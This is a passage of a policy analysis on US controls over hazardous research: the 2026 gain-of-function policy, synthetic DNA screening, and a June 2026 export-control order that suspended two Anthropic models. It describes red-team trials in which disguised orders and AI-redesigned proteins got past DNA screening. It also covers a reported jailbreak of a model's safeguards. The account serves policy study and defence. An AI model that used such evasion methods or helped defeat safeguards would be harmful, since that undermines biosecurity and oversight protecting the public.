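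The policy's wording supports Lipsitch, because it bans work with a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome and allows review of work with a "non-trivial likelihood" of one, but gives no figure for either. For example, a laboratory that adapts a human virus to infect mice so that it can test a vaccine changes which species the virus infects. Whether the government can fund that work depends on whether the result "could" seriously harm society. Under a footnote, officials should also weigh any contribution to medical treatments against the harm. Depending on how strictly officials read these terms, they could stop a great deal of ordinary virology or approve nearly anything with a plausible link to a vaccine.

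The 2025 suspensions give some reason to expect that officials will apply the new policy strictly. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of the full *Science* report, reports that 40 NIH projects were paused, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually consider it a likely source of a sudden pandemic. Some of the other paused projects studied antibodies and did not use a pathogen directly. Officials paused the projects under the executive order, but the new policy largely keeps the order's language.

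The American Society for Microbiology made a broader objection. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps to detect, prevent and treat disease. He also feared that heavy penalties would drive scientists away from valuable work. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) quotes practitioners who disagreed about the ban. An infection-control director thought it undermined the main defence against new diseases, while a consultant welcomed its emphasis on oversight and transparency.

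Supporters also have a reasonable case. Under the 2017 framework, the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether anyone else should review it. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued in a newspaper article that agencies would no longer judge their own work. In MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research*, he also said that most biomedical research brings enormous benefits, and that the closest scrutiny should fall on work that could create extraordinary risks. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* presents the policy as a single clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. The policy does set a single standard, but the critics' examples cast doubt on its clarity.

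Much of the disagreement is about how useful the banned research is. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 audit agreed that such research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of them called the advances incremental. The experts split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. The literature GAO reviewed identified no outbreak that had definitely come from this kind of research, although one expert considered it proven beyond a reasonable doubt that COVID-19 had. People who think the research speeds up vaccines will expect a ban to lead to more deaths, while those who doubt that it does will see little harm in one. The policy leaves reviewers to judge the research's usefulness case by case.

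### Rules that follow federal money

Most of this system consists of conditions on grants and contracts. The main exception is the Select Agent Program, which is based on a statute and also applies to private laboratories, but only if they hold an agent on its list. A company that uses its own money to enhance an unlisted pathogen needs no approval under any of the policies from 2012 to 2026, and officials may not know that its laboratory exists.

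The government accepted this gap because it understood that federal money paid for most research on enhanced pathogens. When GAO asked in 2022 how much of this research was privately funded, White House officials could not say. The NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, had recommended in 2016 that oversight apply regardless of who pays. The July 2026 policy acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all dangerous research would require a new law, and it leaves private funding to a working group. Bills introduced in Congress in early 2025 would not have closed the gap either, because they concerned federal grants.

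Officials have nevertheless attached conditions to federal funding that also cover research the government does not fund. The 2014 policy applied to any institution that took federal life-science funds, and it covered that institution's work on the 15 agents even when a private sponsor paid. Under the 2026 policy, such an institution must examine all its life-science research and report each year any privately funded work that is or might be dangerous. Agencies must treat these reports as confidential business information where appropriate. The policy strongly encourages the institution to stop the privately funded work but does not require it to. A draft on laboratory safety, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would go further by applying NIH's safety rules to all research involving biohazards at any institution that receives NIH money.

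Losing federal grants for five years would be ruinous for a university that depends on them, so the threat is probably as effective as a fine. A company that takes no federal grants has none to lose. The policy only "strongly encourages" such a company to adopt similar procedures, though failing to do so may affect its later eligibility for federal funding and contracts.

Investors and customers pay for most of the leading AI developers' research, which is roughly the reverse of the 2017 framework's assumption that the government funds most of the dangerous work. A government that buys AI services could copy the institution-wide rule and require a developer, as a condition of one contract, to report on all the models it uses internally. This would work as long as the developer wanted the contract more than it minded the reporting. KMS Industries accepted secrecy rules on similar terms, but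 a large AI company may need the government less than KMS did.

Even in federally funded laboratories, the 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The rules on dangerous research apply once somebody proposes to make the agent. So for now, a federally funded scientist may use a model to design a virus that she could not get federal money to build. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

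### Recognising the danger beforehand

Under the 2014 and 2026 policies, the researcher first judges whether her project is dangerous. If she does not think it is, the committee may never examine it closely, and the funding agency sees only her statement and the proposal. The 2017 framework relied instead on the funding agency to spot the danger in a proposal. In the account that Huxiu translated, Gronvall objects that researchers often cannot predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it.

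Some research is easier than other research to recognize as dangerous in advance. A competent reviewer should catch the danger in a proposal to make a virus spread through the air. Exploratory work is harder to judge. Nobody knew what the newly found bat coronaviruses could do in people, and because the rule required review only for expected dangers, the study went ahead under ordinary oversight.

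The duty to stop and report, which applies throughout a project, is the 2026 policy's best provision for unforeseen dangers because it does not require researchers to predict them. But researchers can also lose funding under the policy for failing to "recognize" dangerous results that they did not anticipate. A cautious scientist might move to a safer subject or send every project to the review body, which would then have less time for the serious ones. Random audits should catch some people who conceal a danger or are careless about it, but they will help less with dangers that the auditors also fail to foresee.

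AI developers face a similar difficulty. Before training a model, a company can estimate its general level of ability but cannot list everything it will be able to do. Staff find out by running the model, which is already internal use. A single review before training would therefore share a weakness of the 2017 framework, because officials would have to rely on what someone reasonably anticipates. A duty to halt and report within a day of a dangerous finding would suit AI better, although, as in virology, it would take effect only after the danger already exists.

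Such a duty also depends on someone being willing to report. In a federally funded laboratory, the researcher who finds a problem has an interest in continuing, but her institution's committee may have no stake in the project, and the funding agency and review body are both outside the institution. When an AI company pays for its own research, the people who first see what a new model can do and the managers who decide whether to report it may all work for the company, which wants to use the model.

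## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many of the genetic sequences that worry biosecurity officials are already public. Scientists worked out the sequence of poliovirus in 1981, and anyone can search GenBank, the NIH database of published DNA sequences. Reviewing research proposals may stop a federally funded scientist from making a new virus, but it can't withdraw a sequence published decades ago. Governments can still control the step from a sequence in a computer file to physical DNA or RNA. Laboratories usually order this material from a company, which can check both the sequence and the customer before it makes or ships anything. These checks are called synthesis screening.

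*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when three scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made infectious poliovirus from sequence data and commercially available DNA. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, said they intended the work as a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing". In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* invented a company, gave a London house as its address and bought a piece of the smallpox genome. The piece contained only 78 of the genome's about 185,000 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA and RNA, and scientists had helped him keep the hazard low. His article also reported that many companies did not check their orders, or did so only some of the time.

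DNA screening partly supports the objection that older rules control physical things, because companies withhold a material, the synthetic DNA. But the hazard starts as information that can be copied, and governments have found a way to limit the use of that information without making it secret. This works only while most users have to go through a supplier.

### How a company handles an order

Suppose a university biologist orders a gene from a member of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group founded in 2009. IGSC members follow a common protocol and, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, account for most of the world market.

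The company first checks the customer. It asks for her institution, shipping address, country, phone number and email, and looks for her name on government lists of people it may not supply. Staff also watch for warning signs, such as an unusual payment method or a project that does not fit her job. A customer with no institution or publications can offer references instead.

Software then compares her sequence with databases of known ones. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes the usual test, called "best match". The software finds the known sequence that most resembles the order, and flags the order if that match is a sequence of concern, a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein, so the software also translates the order into proteins and compares those.

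When an order is flagged, a human expert reviews the match and either accepts the order, accepts it subject to more checks on the customer, or rejects it. A flagged order may be legitimate, because many genes from dangerous organisms do no harm by themselves, and a vaccine researcher may have good reason to order one that could. For the further checks, the company asks who will use the DNA and for what purpose. If the answers leave doubts, under US guidance it should contact the weapons-of-mass-destruction coordinator at the nearest office of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). IGSC members keep their screening records for at least eight years.

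Customers have no formal way to appeal when a company rejects their order. Some people asked for an appeals process when the US health department drafted its guidance, but the department declined because companies already reserve the right to refuse orders for many reasons. The decision therefore rests with a private company, which loses a sale whenever it refuses an order.

Human review is also the expensive part of screening. In 2009 two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed replacing it with software that would check orders against a fixed list of dangerous sequences. This would have been faster and cheaper, but critics pointed out that it was less thorough than what many firms already did, and the two companies soon dropped the plan. Since then the price of DNA has continued to fall, while expert reviewers have remained expensive. Commenters in a 2020 government consultation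 said screening had become a markedly larger share of the cost of making short strands.

### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

Companies began screening partly to head off badly written laws. In 2004 Congress made producing the smallpox virus without permission a crime punishable by 25 years to life in prison. The law defined the virus to include anything with at least 85 per cent of its gene sequence, which arguably covered the related virus used in smallpox vaccine. Suppliers worried that they might unknowingly help commit a felony by filling an ordinary order. The Atomic Energy Commission's abandoned rule on private research had raised the same problem.

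The government's biosecurity advisory board, the NSABB, recommended in 2006 that Congress repeal the smallpox provision. It also recommended common screening standards and federal funding rules that would require researchers to buy from companies that met those standards. An official working group chose voluntary guidance instead, because officials could revise it more easily than a law and would not need to set up a regulator.

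The result was HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), which *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes as the first national guidance of its kind. The draft had applied only to DNA of at least 200 nucleotides. When commenters called this limit arbitrary, the department agreed and asked companies to screen every order for double-stranded DNA, using a method that would detect a dangerous stretch of 200 nucleotides inside a longer order. The guidance covered only organisms already on the government's control lists. Officials declined to supply a wider list of harmful sequences because nobody could yet reliably predict what a sequence would do from the sequence alone.

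A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that compliance with voluntary screening was widespread. But according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), smaller suppliers still screened inconsistently in 2024, and no country legally required screening.

The health department revised its guidance in 2023. ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening* lists the main changes, which included shortening the screening length to 50 nucleotides and extending screening to RNA, single-stranded DNA, and harmful sequences from organisms that are not on any official list. The revised guidance also has recommendations for customers and for makers of benchtop synthesisers, which produce DNA in the user's laboratory.

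In 2024 the White House science office adopted an idea the advisory board had proposed 18 years earlier. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, recipients of federal life-science funding had to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from suppliers that followed the framework, and the suppliers vouched for their own compliance. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had told federal agencies to write technical standards and stress-test the screening, but they had not finished either task when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

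The 2024 framework's first stage was due to start on 26 April 2025, and a stricter second stage in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. On 5 May 2025 Trump told the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the replacement took 18 months. Epstein and colleagues learned from talking to researchers that, in the meantime, some scientists thought the 2023 guidance still applied and others thought the 2024 framework had ended it.

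| | 2010 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Condition of federal funding | Condition of federal funding, fully in force from October 2027 |
| Length threshold (nucleotides) | 200 | 50 | 200, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 |
| Outside check on screening | None | None | None; suppliers attest to their own compliance | Federal institute verifies screeners and tests suppliers |
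| Benchtop machines | Not covered | Advice to makers | Checks on buyers | Machine must refuse unauthorised jobs |
| Records | 8 years | 3 years, or 8 if possible | At least 3 years | At least 8 years |

### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy's requirements. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from an "Adherent Supplier". To qualify, a supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a verified screener, confirm who its customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The health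 department will publish a list of qualifying suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

The biggest change from 2024 is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that develops technical standards, will write the screening rules and verify that screeners follow them. It will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and send deceptive test orders to see whether screeners and suppliers catch them. Screeners must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. When the screener is a separate firm, a supplier that wants to keep a customer no longer decides alone whether to report a suspicious order.

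Benchtop machines threaten order screening because a laboratory that owns one does not have to order its DNA. It is in much the same position as an AI developer that runs its own model. The 2024 framework had manufacturers check who bought the machines. Under the 2026 policy, the machine must also block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, although it may work offline to a limited extent under conditions that NIST has verified. This rule comes closest of any in the DNA regime to governing internal use, since it still applies on the user's premises long after the sale. But it relies on a manufacturer to build in the lock, whereas an AI developer makes its own model. Any comparable lock would have to be in something the developer buys, such as its chips.

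A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. Compliance also affects the government's payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. One scientist's violation can count against her whole institution, as it can under the research policy.

The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of an article in *Science*, reports his remarks. His worry is serious because the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and no supplier can qualify until NIST has verified a screener for it to use. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at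 MIT, also welcomes the policy, but objects that it does not cover pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides. Gronvall points out that the rule on benchtop machines applies only to new ones. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to take back machines already in laboratories.

### Buyers and suppliers outside the policy

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25 per cent of US research on human pathogens is done without federal funding. According to NTI, the policy encourages screening of all orders but provides no way to enforce it. A supplier that sells to both federal grantees and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, as Esvelt hopes, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

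The 25 per cent figure is a poor measure of the remaining danger because somebody planning an attack can try several suppliers until one agrees to sell, a practice Mehta and Hopkins call "venue shopping". The IGSC created its common protocol partly to prevent this. A funding rule constrains honest researchers, who have grants to lose, but affects dishonest buyers only to the extent that it leads suppliers to check everybody.

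Two bipartisan bills in Congress address this gap. S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would make every supplier selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the United States check sequences and customers. The Commerce Department would draw up the list of sequences. Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article in favour of the bill, says it also provides for audits and adversarial testing. House members introduced H.R. 10197 on 31 August 2026, and Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as before the Committee on Energy and Commerce. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. A statute would be harder to undo than the 2024 framework, which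 an executive order ended.

The companies that would have to obey such a law largely support it. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter for mandatory screening whose signatories include leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. A universal rule would stop rivals from undercutting these manufacturers by skipping screening. The AI executives were asking for a rule that another industry would mostly pay for, so their signatures are weaker evidence that they would accept similar checks on their own work.

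Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can absorb the costs of regulation more easily than small ones, so a law might entrench the large ones. Free screening software reduces this problem, but suppliers still have to pay for human experts. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) argues that uniform rules would help competition, and cites a UK-focused estimate that screening yields roughly £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Any such ratio depends heavily on how likely an attack is assumed to be. Two of the paper's three authors work for an advocacy group.

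The United Kingdom published voluntary guidance in October 2024 that resembles the American guidance of 2023. It recommends that suppliers have customers update their details every 18 months. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would impose a legal duty on every business selling synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union. Member states would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5 per cent of their annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027. A New Zealand bill that would require screening has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

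China has no national screening policy, although BGI and other large Chinese suppliers belong to the IGSC and say they screen. American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, so foreign companies have a strong commercial reason to meet American standards. Mehta and Hopkins think a law covering the whole US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. But a malicious buyer abroad could still look for a supplier that does no business with Americans. Market pressure should work better on large exporters than on small local firms.

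### How well the checks work

Screening software recognises known hazards well. For *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, NIST sent developers a set of sequences without revealing which ones it considered dangerous. Every tool caught more than 95 per cent of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97 per cent of the whole set correctly. Many of the disagreements came from different ideas of what counts as a sequence of concern.

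Similar disagreements appeared in a much larger comparison, reported in *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*. Four screening systems sorted 1.1 million sequences from controlled pathogens and toxins, their uncontrolled relatives and other sources. The systems agreed on more than 80 per cent of them. Experts then wrote a rubric for resolving the rest, covering viruses that could start a human pandemic, controlled toxins and common types of low-risk gene. Without shared definitions, two companies that follow the guidance can reach opposite decisions about the same order. NIST's official list should reduce this problem.

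People who try to deceive the screening have had more success. In a trial that Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Esvelt reported in May 2024, researchers sent 38 suppliers disguised orders for DNA from which a laboratory could have reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. Epstein and colleagues report that 36 of the 38 were willing to provide it. Twelve of the companies belonged to the IGSC.

The consortium called the trial misleading. It said the companies knew the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had carried out their sequence and customer checks correctly. This is partly fair, since a supplier might have asked a stranger harder questions, and the trial can't show how often a stranger would have succeeded. But if the members did follow their procedures correctly, those procedures were too weak to stop disguised orders from a trusted customer, and an employee or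 student at a respected laboratory might also have bad intentions. Esvelt founded the SecureDNA Foundation, which offers its own screening system, so he has an interest in the debate as well as expertise.

AI has created another way to disguise an order. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, researchers from Microsoft, DNA suppliers and screening developers used AI design tools to rewrite harmful proteins into versions that screening software might miss but that might still work. Some tools missed many of these versions. The developers then updated their software, and in a second round it flagged all but 3 per cent of the dangerous orders. The researchers relied only on computer predictions to judge whether the proteins might work. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that it is hard to use current design tools to make a protein that both works and looks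 different enough to get past the updated software.

The follow-up paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), examined whether the updated software could still recognise the redesigned sequences after they had been cut into short pieces. The researchers divided 5,505 sequences into about 700,000 fragments of 25 to 200 nucleotides and ran these through four tools. Two tools detected the sequences robustly from fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the threshold in the new federal policy. A third missed too many dangerous sequences, especially at shorter lengths, and the fourth raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better.

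These results are encouraging, though the test was somewhat lenient. Wittmann and colleagues used only sequences that at least three of the four tools had already caught at full length, so the experiment measured how much cutting the sequences reduced detection, not how many redesigned proteins escape detection altogether. They also counted a sequence as caught if the software flagged any one of its fragments. That rule is sensible for a company that can see the whole order, but it makes detection easier. Performance at 50 nucleotides still varied widely among the four tools, so a supplier's choice of software matters.

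The researchers do not expect this success to last, because their software flags sequences that resemble known hazards and will fail if AI can design harmful proteins that resemble nothing in the databases. Some developers are working on software that predicts what a sequence does, but none of it is ready for live orders. For very short fragments, nobody knows whether such prediction is possible, so companies may have to rely more on the customer's identity and other orders. An official list alone won't solve this, and NIST will have to keep revising its tests as the design tools improve.

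Experts also disagree about how much even perfect screening would achieve. Epstein and colleagues describe one group that thinks the requirements are largely for show, because universities and funders already oversee the laboratories that use synthetic DNA. Another group values screening mainly because it protects suppliers from legal liability and scandal. A third fears that AI will help unskilled people make pandemic viruses, and wants universal screening soon. Some sceptics add that building a virus takes practical skill that can't be learned from its sequence. James Frank made a similar point about stolen bomb blueprints. Gronvall, who supports screening, notes that there are other ways to obtain or alter a pathogen, and would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

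Screening is probably most useful against people who have the skill to assemble a virus but no access to one and no respectable laboratory to order through. The main uncertainty in the debate is how many such people exist, and AI assistance could well increase the number.

### Keeping the hazard lists secret

DNA screening has created new secrets, although it began with sequences that were already public. A screener needs a list of the sequences that make organisms dangerous. Most of them may be in public databases, but a list that picks them out from millions of harmless ones could help an attacker. The government had made the same argument about Morland's hydrogen-bomb article. In its 2023 guidance, the health department encouraged industry to build a database of harmful sequences, provided it was protected from misuse. Some commenters had warned that publishing such a database for the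 sake of transparency would create an information hazard.

Customers also want to keep their orders private. A drug company's order may reveal its next product, so the company doesn't want to send the sequence to an outside screener. Blackwatch, one of the earliest screening programs, protected customers by checking orders on the supplier's own premises, but this meant giving each supplier a copy of the list used for the check.

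SecureDNA, a project that began at MIT in 2019, breaks each order into fragments, encrypts them, and compares them with an encrypted list of hazards. The screener can find a match without reading the customer's order, and the supplier can learn that an order is dangerous without seeing the rest of the list. The software is free, so even a small supplier can check orders against a list it never holds. A clearance system like the Energy Department's, by contrast, depends on trusting each person who sees a secret. Every flag still reveals that one sequence is on the list, so SecureDNA also needs checks on who is asking and how often.

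Researchers who test the screening have a similar problem, because their data show which dangerous sequences the software misses. Wittmann and colleagues published their methods and overall results but withheld the fragments and the record of which ones each tool flagged. Access is tiered: everybody can read the findings, but only approved applicants can obtain the hazardous details. They apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an organisation in Geneva that also provides free screening software.

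The American government had wanted something like this for the bird flu papers in 2011, but failed because no agency would run it. The screening researchers had an easier task because the people who need their data are mostly software developers and suppliers, a much smaller group than the world's flu laboratories and health ministries, and nobody needs the data quickly to spot an outbreak. Before publishing, the researchers also arranged for an organisation to handle requests.

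*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also wants "strategic ambiguity", meaning that an attacker should not be able to tell easily which suppliers might let an order through. Up to a fifth of suppliers might still not be screening if the first target is met, so the strategy depends on attackers not knowing which ones they are.

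The new federal policy works against this aim. Grantees need a public list of Adherent Suppliers to know where they may buy, but the list also helps an attacker narrow down which suppliers might not screen. Publishing detailed test results for each supplier would help attackers even more, although customers and Congress have a legitimate interest in knowing whether the checks work. A law requiring every supplier to screen would remove most of the conflict, because a public list of approved suppliers would then include every company that could legally sell.

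## The June 2026 export-control order on two AI models

DNA screening works through suppliers, but a developer that has trained its own model does not need a supplier. In June 2026, US officials restricted two AI models by sending an order directly to their developer, Anthropic, under rules written for exports. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order lasted 18 days and covered some of Anthropic's own employees as well as its customers.

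### Deemed exports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the bureau's rules, the Export Administration Regulations. In these rules, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so they can cover a blueprint as well as the machine it describes.

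Under these rules, sharing information inside the United States can count as an export. If an American firm shows controlled technology or source code to an Indian engineer in its California office, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a "deemed export". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the regulation, which assigns the export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons, so the firm could show them the same material freely.

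Like nuclear secrecy law, the deemed-export rule can treat disclosure to a company's own staff as a transfer. But a nuclear clearance depends on an investigation of the individual, whereas a firm's need for an export licence depends first on the employee's nationality.

A company can usually check a published list to see whether its product needs a licence. BIS can also write to a single company to say that it now needs a licence for a particular export. This "is informed" letter takes effect immediately, without public notice or a comment period. BIS had already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

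### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with certain safeguards lifted. Anthropic had tightly limited access to Mythos because of its hacking abilities, and relied on the safeguards to keep the public from using those abilities through Fable.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report showing a jailbreak, a way to get past the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with senior officials that the jailbreak was narrow. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the government gave the company 90 minutes to pull the model.

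The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any foreign person "wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans.

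Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first, in the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern some factual basis, but finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person. A rule about Chinese and Russian intelligence is also an odd basis for restricting a Canadian customer, and Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence use he had in mind.

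### The argument over the jailbreak

Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter, but an official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the administration. The official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its own systems, perhaps for a few weeks. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

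Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new one. But it supported a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

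S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also testified that the order had not needed the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The timing makes it hard to believe that Amazon's call played no part. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned release several times and heard no objection, yet the letter came a day after Amazon's call.

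The public record does not establish how dangerous the jailbreak was. Kessler did not describe the government's assessment, and Anthropic was assessing a report that it only believed to be the basis for the order. Both sides were arguing about what outsiders could do with a released model, and there is no sign that officials were worried about Anthropic's own use of the models. The order covered Anthropic's employees because the deemed-export rule covers them. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* similarly says the focus on foreign nationals most likely came from using the only legal tool immediately available.

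### How the order ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place for some users of Mythos 5. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the list contained more than 100 American companies, government agencies and other institutions.

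The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, although it was the version with more safeguards. This makes some sense, because the government could choose who received Mythos, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The table shows who legally needed a licence at each stage.

| | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June | After 30 June |
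|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Both models | Fable 5 only | Neither |
| Foreign employees of approved organisations | Both models | Fable 5 only | Neither |
| All other foreign nationals | Both models | Both models | Neither |
| US citizens and permanent residents | Neither | Neither | Neither |

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report them, tell the government about malicious activity involving either model, and work with officials on how to release current and future models (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

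The Atomic Energy Commission had likewise settled for a contract with KMS Industries, although its General Counsel had objected that separate bargains made equal treatment difficult. Representative Gregory Meeks made a similar complaint at Kessler's hearing, saying that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

### Internal use during the 18 days

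It is not publicly known how far Anthropic's staff stopped using the two models. The letter barred foreign employees from using them without a licence, and Albergotti (2026) pointed out in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that many of the company's employees are foreign nationals. Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order* cites multiple reports that some employees were affected. The exemption of 26 June also suggests that the restriction on staff mattered in practice, since there would otherwise have been little reason to lift it separately.

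None of this shows what the American employees did. They needed no licence, so Anthropic could have let them continue. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company suspended access "for all users", but does not specify whether this included its own staff. The phrase is also unreliable evidence of who lost access, because Outlook Business reported that some early users still had access to Mythos.

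It is also unknown whether the models kept working autonomously inside the company. Greenberg Traurig warned Anthropic's customers that an internal tool or autonomous agent could cause a deemed export if foreign employees could use the model through it. On that reading, a system supervised only by Americans would have needed no licence. Anthropic could apparently have kept using Mythos 5 to build a more capable model throughout the 18 days, as long as its foreign employees had no access to it.

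### An order that sorted people by nationality

The order took effect much faster than most of the older controls on information. The Atomic Energy Commission spent five years on a rule for private nuclear research and never issued it, whereas Lutnick's letter took two commercial models offline in an evening. Although weights are easy to copy, the order worked because Anthropic still controlled them and had strong reasons to obey. A letter would have done far less to restrict a model whose weights anyone could already download.

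Within Anthropic, however, the order divided people by nationality, which had little to do with the danger. A French researcher trying to repair Fable's safeguards needed a licence, while an American employee who wanted to misuse the model did not. Rozenshtein warned that controls on foreign staff might shut out some of the researchers who could fix the problem, and would eventually make it hard for American companies to recruit the foreign talent they depend on.

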